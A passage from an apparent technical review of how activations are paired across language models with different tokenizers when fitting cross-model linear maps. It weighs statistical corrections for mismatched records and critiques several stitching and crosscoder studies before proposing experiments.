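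Wrong pairs do more harm when they are all wrong in the same way than when their errors vary. If a rule always pairs the last digit of a number with the activation of the following comma, the fitted map converts digit activations into something like comma activations. The same could happen with names or non-Latin text, wherever the tokenizers disagree in a regular way. Only separate scores for these kinds of text would reveal the problem.

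Discarding doubtful pairs avoids wrong targets but changes the sample. *Regression Analysis of Data Files that Are Computer Matched* (Scheuren and Winkler, 1993) describes this problem for government records. People with low incomes may be harder to match by name and address, so a study of income that keeps only the confident matches could be seriously biased. The strict offset rule and the text-matching failures skew the sample of pairs in a similar way, but this does little harm if one linear map suits all text.

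### Different next tokens at a shared boundary

Activations paired correctly at a shared boundary can still differ because the models predict different tokens. In the invented example, the source model predicts " Kow" after "In 1989", while the target model predicts " Kowal".

This matters most in the last layers. The probability of a vocabulary entry is proportional to exp(u·h), where h is the final activation and u is the entry's unembedding. Suppose both models assign a probability of 50% to "Kowalski" as the next word and 30% to "Kowloon". The source tokenizer splits both names after " Kow", while the target tokenizer has the tokens " Kowal" and " Kowloon".

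The source's final activation then has to give 80% probability to " Kow", but it doesn't have to encode how that 80% is divided between the two names, because the source model can compute the division one token later. The target's activation must already encode the division, so a map from source to target can recover it only if the source's activation happens to contain it.

When mapping from target to source, the problem is instead that an affine map can only approximate the sum of two probabilities. The target's activation contains enough information, because 50% and 30% add up to 80%. But the dot products correspond to logarithms of probabilities, and log(eᵃ + eᵇ) is not a linear function of a and b. Byte-level distillation methods can add the probabilities directly.

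In the equation y = Wx + ε, this mismatch is part of ε. It lowers the best possible score, which neither cleaner pairs nor more data would raise. The mismatch is a real difference between the models, although the tokenizers cause it.

Gorbett and Jana found that their maps failed almost entirely in early and middle layers and worked only in the last one or two. They conclude that the models have similar output spaces rather than similar reasoning. Differences in the next token should also matter most in those last layers. Their joined models produced better text when the tokenizers were more alike, but this could happen even if every training pair were correct.

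To estimate the size of the effect, a researcher could group the shared boundaries by whether both models have the same next token, then compute explained variance for each group at every layer. Positions before rare names may be harder to map for other reasons, so a gap between the groups is more informative if it widens towards the last layer. The gap would probably understate the effect, because an activation encodes many possible continuations, and some of those have different tokens in the two models even when the actual next token is the same.

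### What statisticians know about mismatched records

Statisticians have dealt with wrong pairs for decades, because agencies often combine files about the same people without a shared ID number. In 1965, Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan showed that even moderate matching errors can severely bias a regression. They assumed that every record has the same chance of a correct match, and that a mismatched record is equally likely to be paired with any of the others. Scheuren and Winkler doubt that the second assumption ever holds, because a misspelled name makes some wrong matches much more likely than others. The same objection applies to tokens, whose wrong partners are usually neighbours.

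When wrong pairs are unrelated and their rate α is known, Scheuren and Winkler correct the slope by multiplying it by 1/(1 − α). For an activation map, this means dividing Ŵ by 1 − α and then recalculating the constant b.

Lahiri and Larsen (2005), in *Regression Analysis with Linked Data*, derived an unbiased estimator for cases where the probability of each possible match is known. Let qᵢⱼ be the probability that the target activation in row i really belongs to source activation j. The expected target is then

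Σⱼ qᵢⱼWxⱼ,

so one can replace each source activation with the weighted average Σⱼ qᵢⱼxⱼ before fitting. If a target activation belongs to xₜ with a probability of 90% and to xₜ₊₁ with 10%, the row becomes 0.9xₜ + 0.1xₜ₊₁. Unlike simple rescaling, this can correct off-by-one errors.

Analysts who receive already linked data often don't know these probabilities. For such cases, Zhang and Tuoto (2020) describe a much simpler model, introduced by Chambers in 2009, that represents linkage errors with a single constant.

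### Finding the wrong pairs

Other methods try to identify the wrong pairs from the data. Slawski and Ben-David (2017) point out in *Linear Regression with Sparsely Permuted Data* that ordinary least squares doesn't converge to the true coefficients even when a small fraction of the pairs is wrong. They treat wrong pairs as outliers and use a regression that limits their influence. This can estimate the coefficients well without finding each record's true partner.

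Finding the partners is much harder. Pananjady, Wainwright and Courtade (2016), in *Linear Regression with an Unknown Permutation*, studied data with one output per record and a completely unknown order. Recovering the exact order requires a signal-to-noise ratio that grows as a power of the number of records n. In their simulations with one predictor, recovery began to succeed at a ratio between about n³ and n⁵, so with 1,000 records the signal would have to be at least a billion times as strong as the noise. They also prove that computing the best order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

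Activations have an advantage here because each pair has thousands of outputs. Slawski, Ben-David and Li prove that a constant signal-to-noise ratio can be enough to recover the correct pairs once the number of outputs grows in line with log n, where n is the number of pairs. For Gorbett and Jana's 1.55 million pairs, log n is only about 14. Their method gives every pair its own correction vector and penalizes the length of these vectors, so most become zero. It then matches each target to the closest prediction. In Slawski, Ben-David and Li's experiments, accuracy dropped more noticeably once over 30% of the pairs were wrong.

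The proof assumes independent, normally distributed inputs, and the matching depends on how different the predictions are. In the temperature example, the method missed the mismatched records of Milwaukee and Pittsburgh because the two cities have similar climates. It also flagged Las Vegas, whose record was correct but fit the linear model poorly. With activations, it would probably find random mistakes easily, miss many off-by-one errors, and flag correct pairs with unusually large activations.

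A later method, from *A general framework for regression with mismatched data based on mixture modelling* (Slawski, West and colleagues, 2024), estimates the probability that each pair is wrong. It alternates between updating these probabilities and fitting the regression, with less weight on pairs that are more likely to be wrong. In a test on 1,000 points along a sine curve, with 20% of the pairs shuffled, an ordinary fit was too smooth, while the corrected fit stayed close to the true curve. The error rate can depend on extra information about each pair. For tokens, this could be whether the decoded strings agree. But the method assumes that the two members of a wrong pair are unrelated, which is false for off-by-one pairs. It also assumes that errors don't depend on the data themselves, which is false when they are concentrated in numbers.

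These papers use examples such as population records, health surveys and temperatures, not activations. Gorbett and Jana fit their maps by least squares with a very small penalty on large weights, which doesn't correct for wrong pairs. Such corrections are also less necessary with language models, because a researcher who still has the text can recompute the end offsets and drop the wrong pairs, whereas an agency can't recover a missing identification number.

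The statistical methods could still be useful for stored activations whose text is lost, or for checking offsets. To check offsets, a researcher could fit a map, sort the pairs by error, and read the text around the worst ones. Automatic re-matching is riskier, because Slawski and Ben-David show that an algorithm that can pair activations in any order finds a relationship even in pure noise. Any score for a re-matched map should therefore come from separate test pairs that were matched by offset in advance.

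## Measurements of how much pairing limits cross-family maps

When a cross-family map scores badly, the cause could be wrongly paired activations, real differences between the models, or the limits of an affine map. The cleanest test would change only the pairing rule and refit the map, but existing measurements are less direct. Gorbett and Jana joined many pairs of models and tested whether the joined models generated better text when their tokenizers were more alike. Other researchers made the pairing exact or nearly exact and measured the remaining error.

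### Tokenizer similarity and text quality

Gorbett and Jana's joined models run the whole source model but only the output layer of the target. Gorbett and Jana fitted each map on 4,000 examples from either MMLU or Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. Each joined model then answered 100 new Alpaca instructions, and two language models graded the answers from 1 to 10.

Gorbett and Jana tested 34 pairs of models, including 23 in which both models had at least 4 billion parameters. Among those 23, the grades correlated strongly with the exact token match rate (r = 0.898) and with vocabulary overlap (r = 0.822). Good pairs, with grades of at least 3.5, had match rates of at least 0.67, while failed pairs had match rates of at most 0.24. Gorbett and Jana conclude that tokenizer compatibility and the size of the source model are the main factors in whether a joined model works.

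Their appendix lists 18 of the 23 larger pairs:

| Source → target | Match rate | Vocabulary overlap | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.68, 4.07 |
| Mistral NeMo → Apertus | 1.000 | 0.999 | 4.35 |
| Qwen → Llama 3 | 0.925 | 0.643 | 4.47, 4.43, 3.99 |
| Llama 3 → Qwen | 0.925 | 0.643 | 4.31, 3.90 |
| Mistral NeMo → Qwen | 0.672 | 0.316 | 4.13 |
| Qwen → Apertus | 0.672 | 0.316 | 3.94 |
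| Qwen → Mistral NeMo | 0.672 | 0.316 | 1.86 |
| Mistral NeMo → Llama 3 | 0.637 | 0.382 | 4.21 |
| Mistral NeMo → Gemma 3 | 0.238 | 0.057 | 1.79, 1.73 |
| Qwen → Gemma 3 | 0.227 | 0.063 | 1.68, 1.31 |
| Mistral NeMo → Mistral-7B | 0.151 | 0.067 | 1.89 |
| Qwen → Mistral-7B | 0.151 | 0.061 | 1.13 |

Two rows contradict the stated thresholds. NeMo to Llama works with a match rate of 0.637, and Qwen to NeMo fails with 0.672. The five missing pairs may have been left out because their grades fall between 2.0 and 3.5, a range for which the appendix has no category.

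The correlation over all 18 pairs is 0.91, but it comes almost entirely from the gap between two clusters of grades. Within the upper cluster (11 pairs) it is 0.38, and within the lower (7 pairs) it is 0.39. With so few pairs, either could easily be chance. The reported significance (p < 0.001) also assumes the pairs are independent, although the same models recur throughout and the pairs involve only five tokenizers.

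### The target model predicts success better

No target model appears in both clusters. Every listed pair with Llama, Qwen or Apertus as its target works, and every pair with Gemma, NeMo or Mistral-7B as its target fails. However, all four source models in the lower cluster also appear in the upper one. Some property of the failing targets' final activations or output layers could therefore explain the results just as well as their tokenizers do.

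Two rows of the table come close to a controlled comparison. Apertus has practically the same tokenizer as Mistral NeMo, so an offset rule gives almost the same pairs whichever of the two is the target. Qwen2.5-7B to Apertus scored 3.94 and Qwen2.5-14B to NeMo scored 1.86, a gap that tokenizers can hardly explain. The sources differ in size, but the larger one did worse.

Gorbett and Jana count NeMo to Apertus as a pair within one family, but different organisations trained the two models, so it is a cross-family map with practically exact pairing. Its grade of 4.35 is within the range for Qwen and Llama (3.90 to 4.47), whose tokenizers differ.

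The decisive test for Gemma, mapping Gemma 12B to Gemma 27B, is missing. The two models have no tokenizer difference, so a failure would point to the target model rather than the pairing. The only Gemma-to-Gemma maps start from the 270-million-parameter model. They scored 1.03 and 1.06, although the small model scores 3.40 on its own. These maps failed despite exact pairing, but the source model may be too small.

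### What the two similarity measures count

The exact token match rate compares tokens by position number, so one extra token early in a text can lower it a lot. Gorbett and Jana pair activations by end offset instead, so a low match rate doesn't mean many of their pairs were wrong.

Ognev and colleagues used four models, including a Qwen and a Gemma. When they matched decoded text, at least 91% of each model's tokens ended a window that all four models shared. Gorbett and Jana's match rate for the Qwen and Gemma tokenizers is 0.227. The two studies used different texts, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

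The vocabulary overlap for Gemma also looks too low. An overlap of 0.063 with Qwen implies about 24,000 shared strings, whereas Llama 3 and Qwen share about 110,000. Notation may explain this, because Gemma's and Mistral-7B's tokenizers mark the space before a word with a different symbol from the one that Qwen, Llama 3 and NeMo use. A program that compares the stored strings would then count " the" as a different token in Gemma and Qwen. This would lower both measures for exactly the pairs at the bottom of the table. Gorbett and Jana don't describe how they compared the strings, so this is a guess, but it is easy to check.

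Even a correctly measured overlap wouldn't isolate the effect of pairing, because overlap also affects how well the source model's next-token prediction suits the target's output layer. Tokenizers can also cause errors when the joined model generates text. One sample from OLMo to Llama contains "Compani on" and "C at s", which looks like a problem with combining word pieces during generation.

### The loss that remains with exact pairs

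The larger models that Gorbett and Jana graded on their own scored between 6.45 and 7.05. The joined models that worked averaged 4.37 with the same or practically the same tokenizer, 4.22 for Qwen and Llama, and 4.09 for the three pairs with match rates around 0.65. Even with exact pairs, joined models scored more than 2 points lower than the larger models alone, and less similar tokenizers were associated with a further loss of about 0.3 points. Even the best joined models write only about as well as Qwen2.5-0.5B alone, which scored 4.00. The averages for joined models exclude joins that failed, so they describe how pairing matters only when a join works.

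On MMLU questions, the tokenizers made no visible difference:

| Source (accuracy alone) | Target | Match rate | Joined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (70%) | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.925 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (70%) | Llama-3-8B | 0.925 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (70%) | Gemma-3-270M | 0.227 | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B (58%) | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B (58%) | Gemma-3-270M | 0.226 | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B (58%) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.925 | 48% |

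Qwen's activations gave the same accuracy through Gemma's output layer as through Llama's. This is an easy test because the output layer only has to pick one of four letters, and both models have processed the same prompt by that point, wherever their tokens end. The result shows that any bad pairs in the training data didn't ruin the map at this position, but not that the map works in the middle of a name.

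### Whole-text vectors and the choice of fitting text

Gorbett and Jana also ran an experiment with text-embedding models. Each model returns one vector for a whole text, so token boundaries can't affect how the vectors are paired. They trained a linear classifier on the target's vectors and then tested it on vectors mapped from the source. The table shows accuracy averaged over three pairs of models (OpenAI to Gemini, Qwen to OpenAI, and Qwen to a Mistral-based model).

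| Dataset | Target's own vectors | Map fitted on the same kind of text | Map fitted on Wikipedia and film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 96.1% | 95.4% | 60.5% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.1% | 98.7% | 66.6% |
| AG News (news topics) | 92.7% | 92.0% | 79.0% |

The maps lost less than one point when fitted on suitable text and 13 to 35 points more when fitted on other text, although the pairs were just as exact. Adding only 128 suitable texts raised the averages to 84.0%, 95.5% and 88.7%. Comparisons of cross-family maps therefore need to use the same fitting text, or the effect of a difference in subject matter could be mistaken for an effect of pairing.

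### The sweep over layers

Gorbett and Jana also mapped between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at six depths. With activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the models, the joined models got 0% on MMLU and produced fragments of rare tokens. At the last layer, they got 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% from Llama to Qwen. One layer earlier, they got 67% and 0%. The 58% is ten points higher than in the main experiment, which seems to use the same setup, so differences of this size may not mean much. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models are compatible only in the last one or two layers.

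Their method doesn't support this conclusion about the middle layers. They decode the mapped activations "through the target LM head", which is the target's output layer, and don't mention running its remaining layers first. An output layer is trained to work on final activations, so it would probably also produce nonsense from Llama's own activations at layer 16. The right control would be to decode those activations the same way. If they also scored 0%, the zeros in the sweep would not be evidence about the quality of the maps.

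The tiny fitting residual that Gorbett and Jana report is probably only solver error, although they take it as evidence that the maps fitted well at every depth. Their loss curves for OLMo-3-7B to Llama-3-8B confirm that such maps don't fit perfectly. With 6,000 examples, the training loss was about 1.54 and the test loss about 0.87. They attribute the rising training loss to overfitting, but overfitting would push the training loss below the test loss.

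Experiments that do run the remaining layers get better results. Baek and colleagues joined Mistral and Llama at 60% depth with a linear layer and got fluent text, although they trained that layer on next-token loss instead of activation pairs.

### A linear map on well-matched text

Ognev and colleagues used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to fit linear maps between the residual streams of their four small models at about 85% depth. The fit used 1.7 million positions where the decoded text matched. The mean explained variance over the twelve ordered pairs of models was 0.610.

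They compared the linear map with their shared sparse autoencoder on the same text-matched pairs. The source model's encoder turns its activation into a code with 128 active features out of 32,768, and the target model's decoder rebuilds the target's activation from that code. The autoencoder explained 0.726 of the variance on average, and it explained 0.085 to 0.179 more than the linear map on each of the twelve model pairs.

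Since both methods used the same pairs, pairing errors alone probably don't explain the gap. But the comparison favours the shared code, which receives information about the activation it has to predict, while the linear map receives only the source activation. In this test, the shared code's active features are apparently chosen by a vote across all four models, including the target. The code is also rescaled using the strength of the target's own response. In an earlier configuration, replacing this rescaling with a learned constant lowered the shared code's score from 0.602 to 0.545, so the leaked information does affect the score. The gap of 0.116 therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how much a better map could improve the score.

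If random wrong pairs were the only reason the map scores 0.610 instead of 1, the formula (1 − α)² from the previous section implies that 22% of the pairs would have to be wrong. That isn't plausible for an alignment that compares the text of every window and finds mostly one-to-one windows. Missing coverage can't explain the shortfall either, because the score includes only positions that aligned.

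Most of the unexplained 39% must therefore come from the limits of a linear map, differences between the models, or the different next tokens at shared boundaries. Ognev and colleagues don't separate these causes, but they report that the shared code scored higher at mid depth (0.652) than at 85% depth (0.602) in the earlier configuration. Different next tokens would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that makes models diverge near the output. These figures don't fit the idea that models are compatible only in their last layers.

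A second test avoids the leaked information. The source alone chose the active features, a fixed constant set the scale, and the rebuilt activations replaced the target's own while its remaining layers ran. The target's next-token loss was converted to a score, where 0 means replacing every activation with the average and 1 means leaving the target unchanged. The score averaged 0.94 with the source's code and ranged from 0.95 to 0.97 with the target's own. Such scores look good because replacing every activation with the average is very damaging, and the target's predictions diverged about twice as far from normal with the source's code as with its own. Still, conversion between families with different tokenizers worked well here at matched positions. There is no corresponding figure for the linear map.

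### Two families with one tokenizer

*NinaXander* avoids the pairing problem by using two models with the same tokenizer, so their activations can be paired exactly by token position. It joins Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer, to RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of attending to every past token. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and much of their training data came from the Pile.

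The best affine maps explained 0.487 of the variance from RWKV to Pythia and 0.535 in the other direction, averaged over five layers. A small nonlinear network, the adapter, reached 0.558 and 0.576 on the same data. The affine scores show that a cross-family map can leave half the variance unexplained even with no pairing errors. They are lower than the 0.610 that Ognev and colleagues reported for models with four different tokenizers. That doesn't show that mixed tokenizers are harmless, because the two experiments also differ in architecture, layers and the amount of data (about 12 training pairs per unknown here, against several hundred in theirs).

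The researchers also put the affine maps into joined models and tested them on the science question sets ARC-Easy and SciQ. On their own, Pythia scores 65.3% on ARC-Easy and 81.0% on SciQ, and RWKV scores 61.8% and 67.0%. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Layers run by the first model | RWKV, then Pythia: ARC-Easy | SciQ | Pythia, then RWKV: ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.9% | 47.5% | 60.2% | 69.6% |
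| 9 | 43.1% | 49.1% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| 17 | 34.8% | 35.9% | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| 25 | 39.4% | 42.7% | 59.2% | 68.2% |

With Pythia first, the affine map worked about as well as the adapter, and accuracy stayed close to that of RWKV alone. With RWKV first, accuracy was 22 to 45 points below Pythia's. The adapter raised it by 8 to 23 points, but the joined models with an adapter were still significantly worse than Pythia in all 16 comparisons. These models share a tokenizer, so the gap can't be due to pairing activations across different tokenizers.

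Explained variance was a poor predictor of accuracy. When mapping from RWKV to Pythia, the adapter explained 0.570 of the variance after 5 layers and 0.567 after 25, yet ARC-Easy accuracy fell from 59.6% to 47.0%. Part of the adapter's loss came from encoding and decoding rather than from crossing families, since it recovered only about 0.70 of the variance when reconstructing a model's own activations.

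When the researchers deliberately matched each RWKV activation with a random Pythia activation at test time, the adapter's score fell from 0.561 to −0.592. This is close to the −0.561 that the formulas in the previous section predict for a least-squares map. Completely wrong test pairs are therefore easy to recognise by their clearly negative scores, but a cross-family score of 0.3 or 0.5 could still come from data with a moderate share of wrong pairs.

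The text used for fitting also mattered here. The adapter was trained only on Alpaca. On Wikipedia text, the model that runs 5 layers of Pythia and then RWKV had a perplexity of 45.0 with the adapter and 21.7 with an affine map fitted on Wikipedia. RWKV alone had a perplexity of 11.3, so even the affine map, fitted on exact pairs and suitable text, nearly doubled it.

Even within one family, high explained variance doesn't guarantee a useful joined model. *NinaXander* describes a result by Zhang and Xin (2026), who mapped activations between small Pythia models with an explained variance of 0.883. Performance on multi-step reasoning questions still fell when the mapped activations replaced the receiving model's own.

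### When a failed transfer counts as a difference between models

Bad pairs are a particular risk when researchers use a map to find out what one model has and another lacks. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama and Qwen with a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. They wanted to check independently whether those features are really exclusive, so they defined an exclusivity score:

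1. They fit a linear map T from model A's activations to model B's.
2. They take the direction d that represents a feature in model A and convert it to Td.
3. They steer model A with d and model B with Td, and have both answer generic prompts.
4. A language model rates how similar the two changes in behaviour are, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

A score of 5 means steering model B with the converted direction didn't produce the same behaviour at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat this as strong evidence that the feature exists only in model A. They scored samples of up to 500 features per category, after removing those that were inactive, hard to interpret or had no clear steering effect. Features that their new design reserves for one model often scored 5, and did so more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder.

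But a transfer can also fail because T is wrong along d. Off-by-one pairs shrink a map most along directions that change from token to token. The converted vector could then be too short to change model B's behaviour, and a feature that both models have would get a 5. The same could happen if a feature is active mainly in text that rarely produces good pairs, such as emoji-filled chats or non-Latin scripts, because the map then has few correct examples to learn how to convert d.

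The crosscoder could have the same error. If the activations for a shared concept are badly paired, the concept seems to occur at different times in the two models, so the crosscoder is less likely to learn one shared feature for it. The score doesn't use the crosscoder's dictionary, but if T was fitted on pairs from the same alignment procedure, both methods could produce the same false difference.

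Imperfect pairing is probably a small problem for most features. Very few texts failed to align for Llama and Qwen, and those failures mostly discarded pairs instead of creating wrong ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken's best-known examples are a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Both concern topics rather than single tokens, and such directions tolerate small pairing shifts well. The Chinese Communist Party feature is worth checking more closely if it is often active on Chinese text, since most of the evidence about the quality of token alignment comes from English.

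A good check is to train a linear probe on model B's activations to predict whether the feature is active in model A, using shared boundaries in text where the feature is often active. If the probe succeeds, model B contains the information, and the 5 may be due to a flaw in the map. This wouldn't be proof, because a model can contain information about a topic without having the same behaviour. To test the other explanation, that the vector was too short, one can lengthen Td to a typical steering strength for model B.

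### An experiment that would isolate pairing

None of these four studies fits the same map under two pairing rules. Alabdulkareem and colleagues came closest when they changed their token alignment and measured a small loss, but an affine map could react differently from their transformer.

Existing methods are enough to run the missing experiment. One could run Qwen and Gemma once on text with plenty of numbers, names and different scripts, and store every activation with its byte offset. One could then fit a separate affine map for each pairing rule at early, middle and late layers, using the same number of pairs each time. The rules should include position number, the next source token, the last source token, shared boundaries and one-to-one windows.

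All the maps should then be tested on the same pairs, taken from shared boundaries in new text. If each map had its own test pairs, a strict pairing rule could score better just because it leaves out the hard cases. Separate scores for one-to-one windows and for numbers and names would show where the choice of rule matters. To test behaviour, one could replace the target model's activations with mapped ones at shared boundaries only, run the remaining layers, and measure the next-token loss. Unmatched positions would keep the target's own activations, so they wouldn't need mapped vectors.

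A second experiment would remove the differences between models by using only one. The model would process the same text twice, first with its normal tokens and then with some words split into smaller tokens from its vocabulary. An affine map would be fitted between the two sets of activations at the token boundaries they share. Without any splits, the identity map would explain all the variance, so any shortfall would come from the changed token boundaries. Artificial splits are probably harder for the model to process than the ones it saw in training, so the shortfall would be an upper estimate of the loss caused by differing token boundaries.

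A third test could compare maps to Apertus from Mistral NeMo and from Qwen. NeMo and Apertus were trained separately, but their activations can be paired almost exactly, while Qwen's tokens differ from Apertus's. If both maps explain about the same share of Apertus's variance, imperfect pairing has little effect there. If the map from NeMo explains much more, tokenizers are a plausible cause, though NeMo could also be more similar to Apertus for other reasons.
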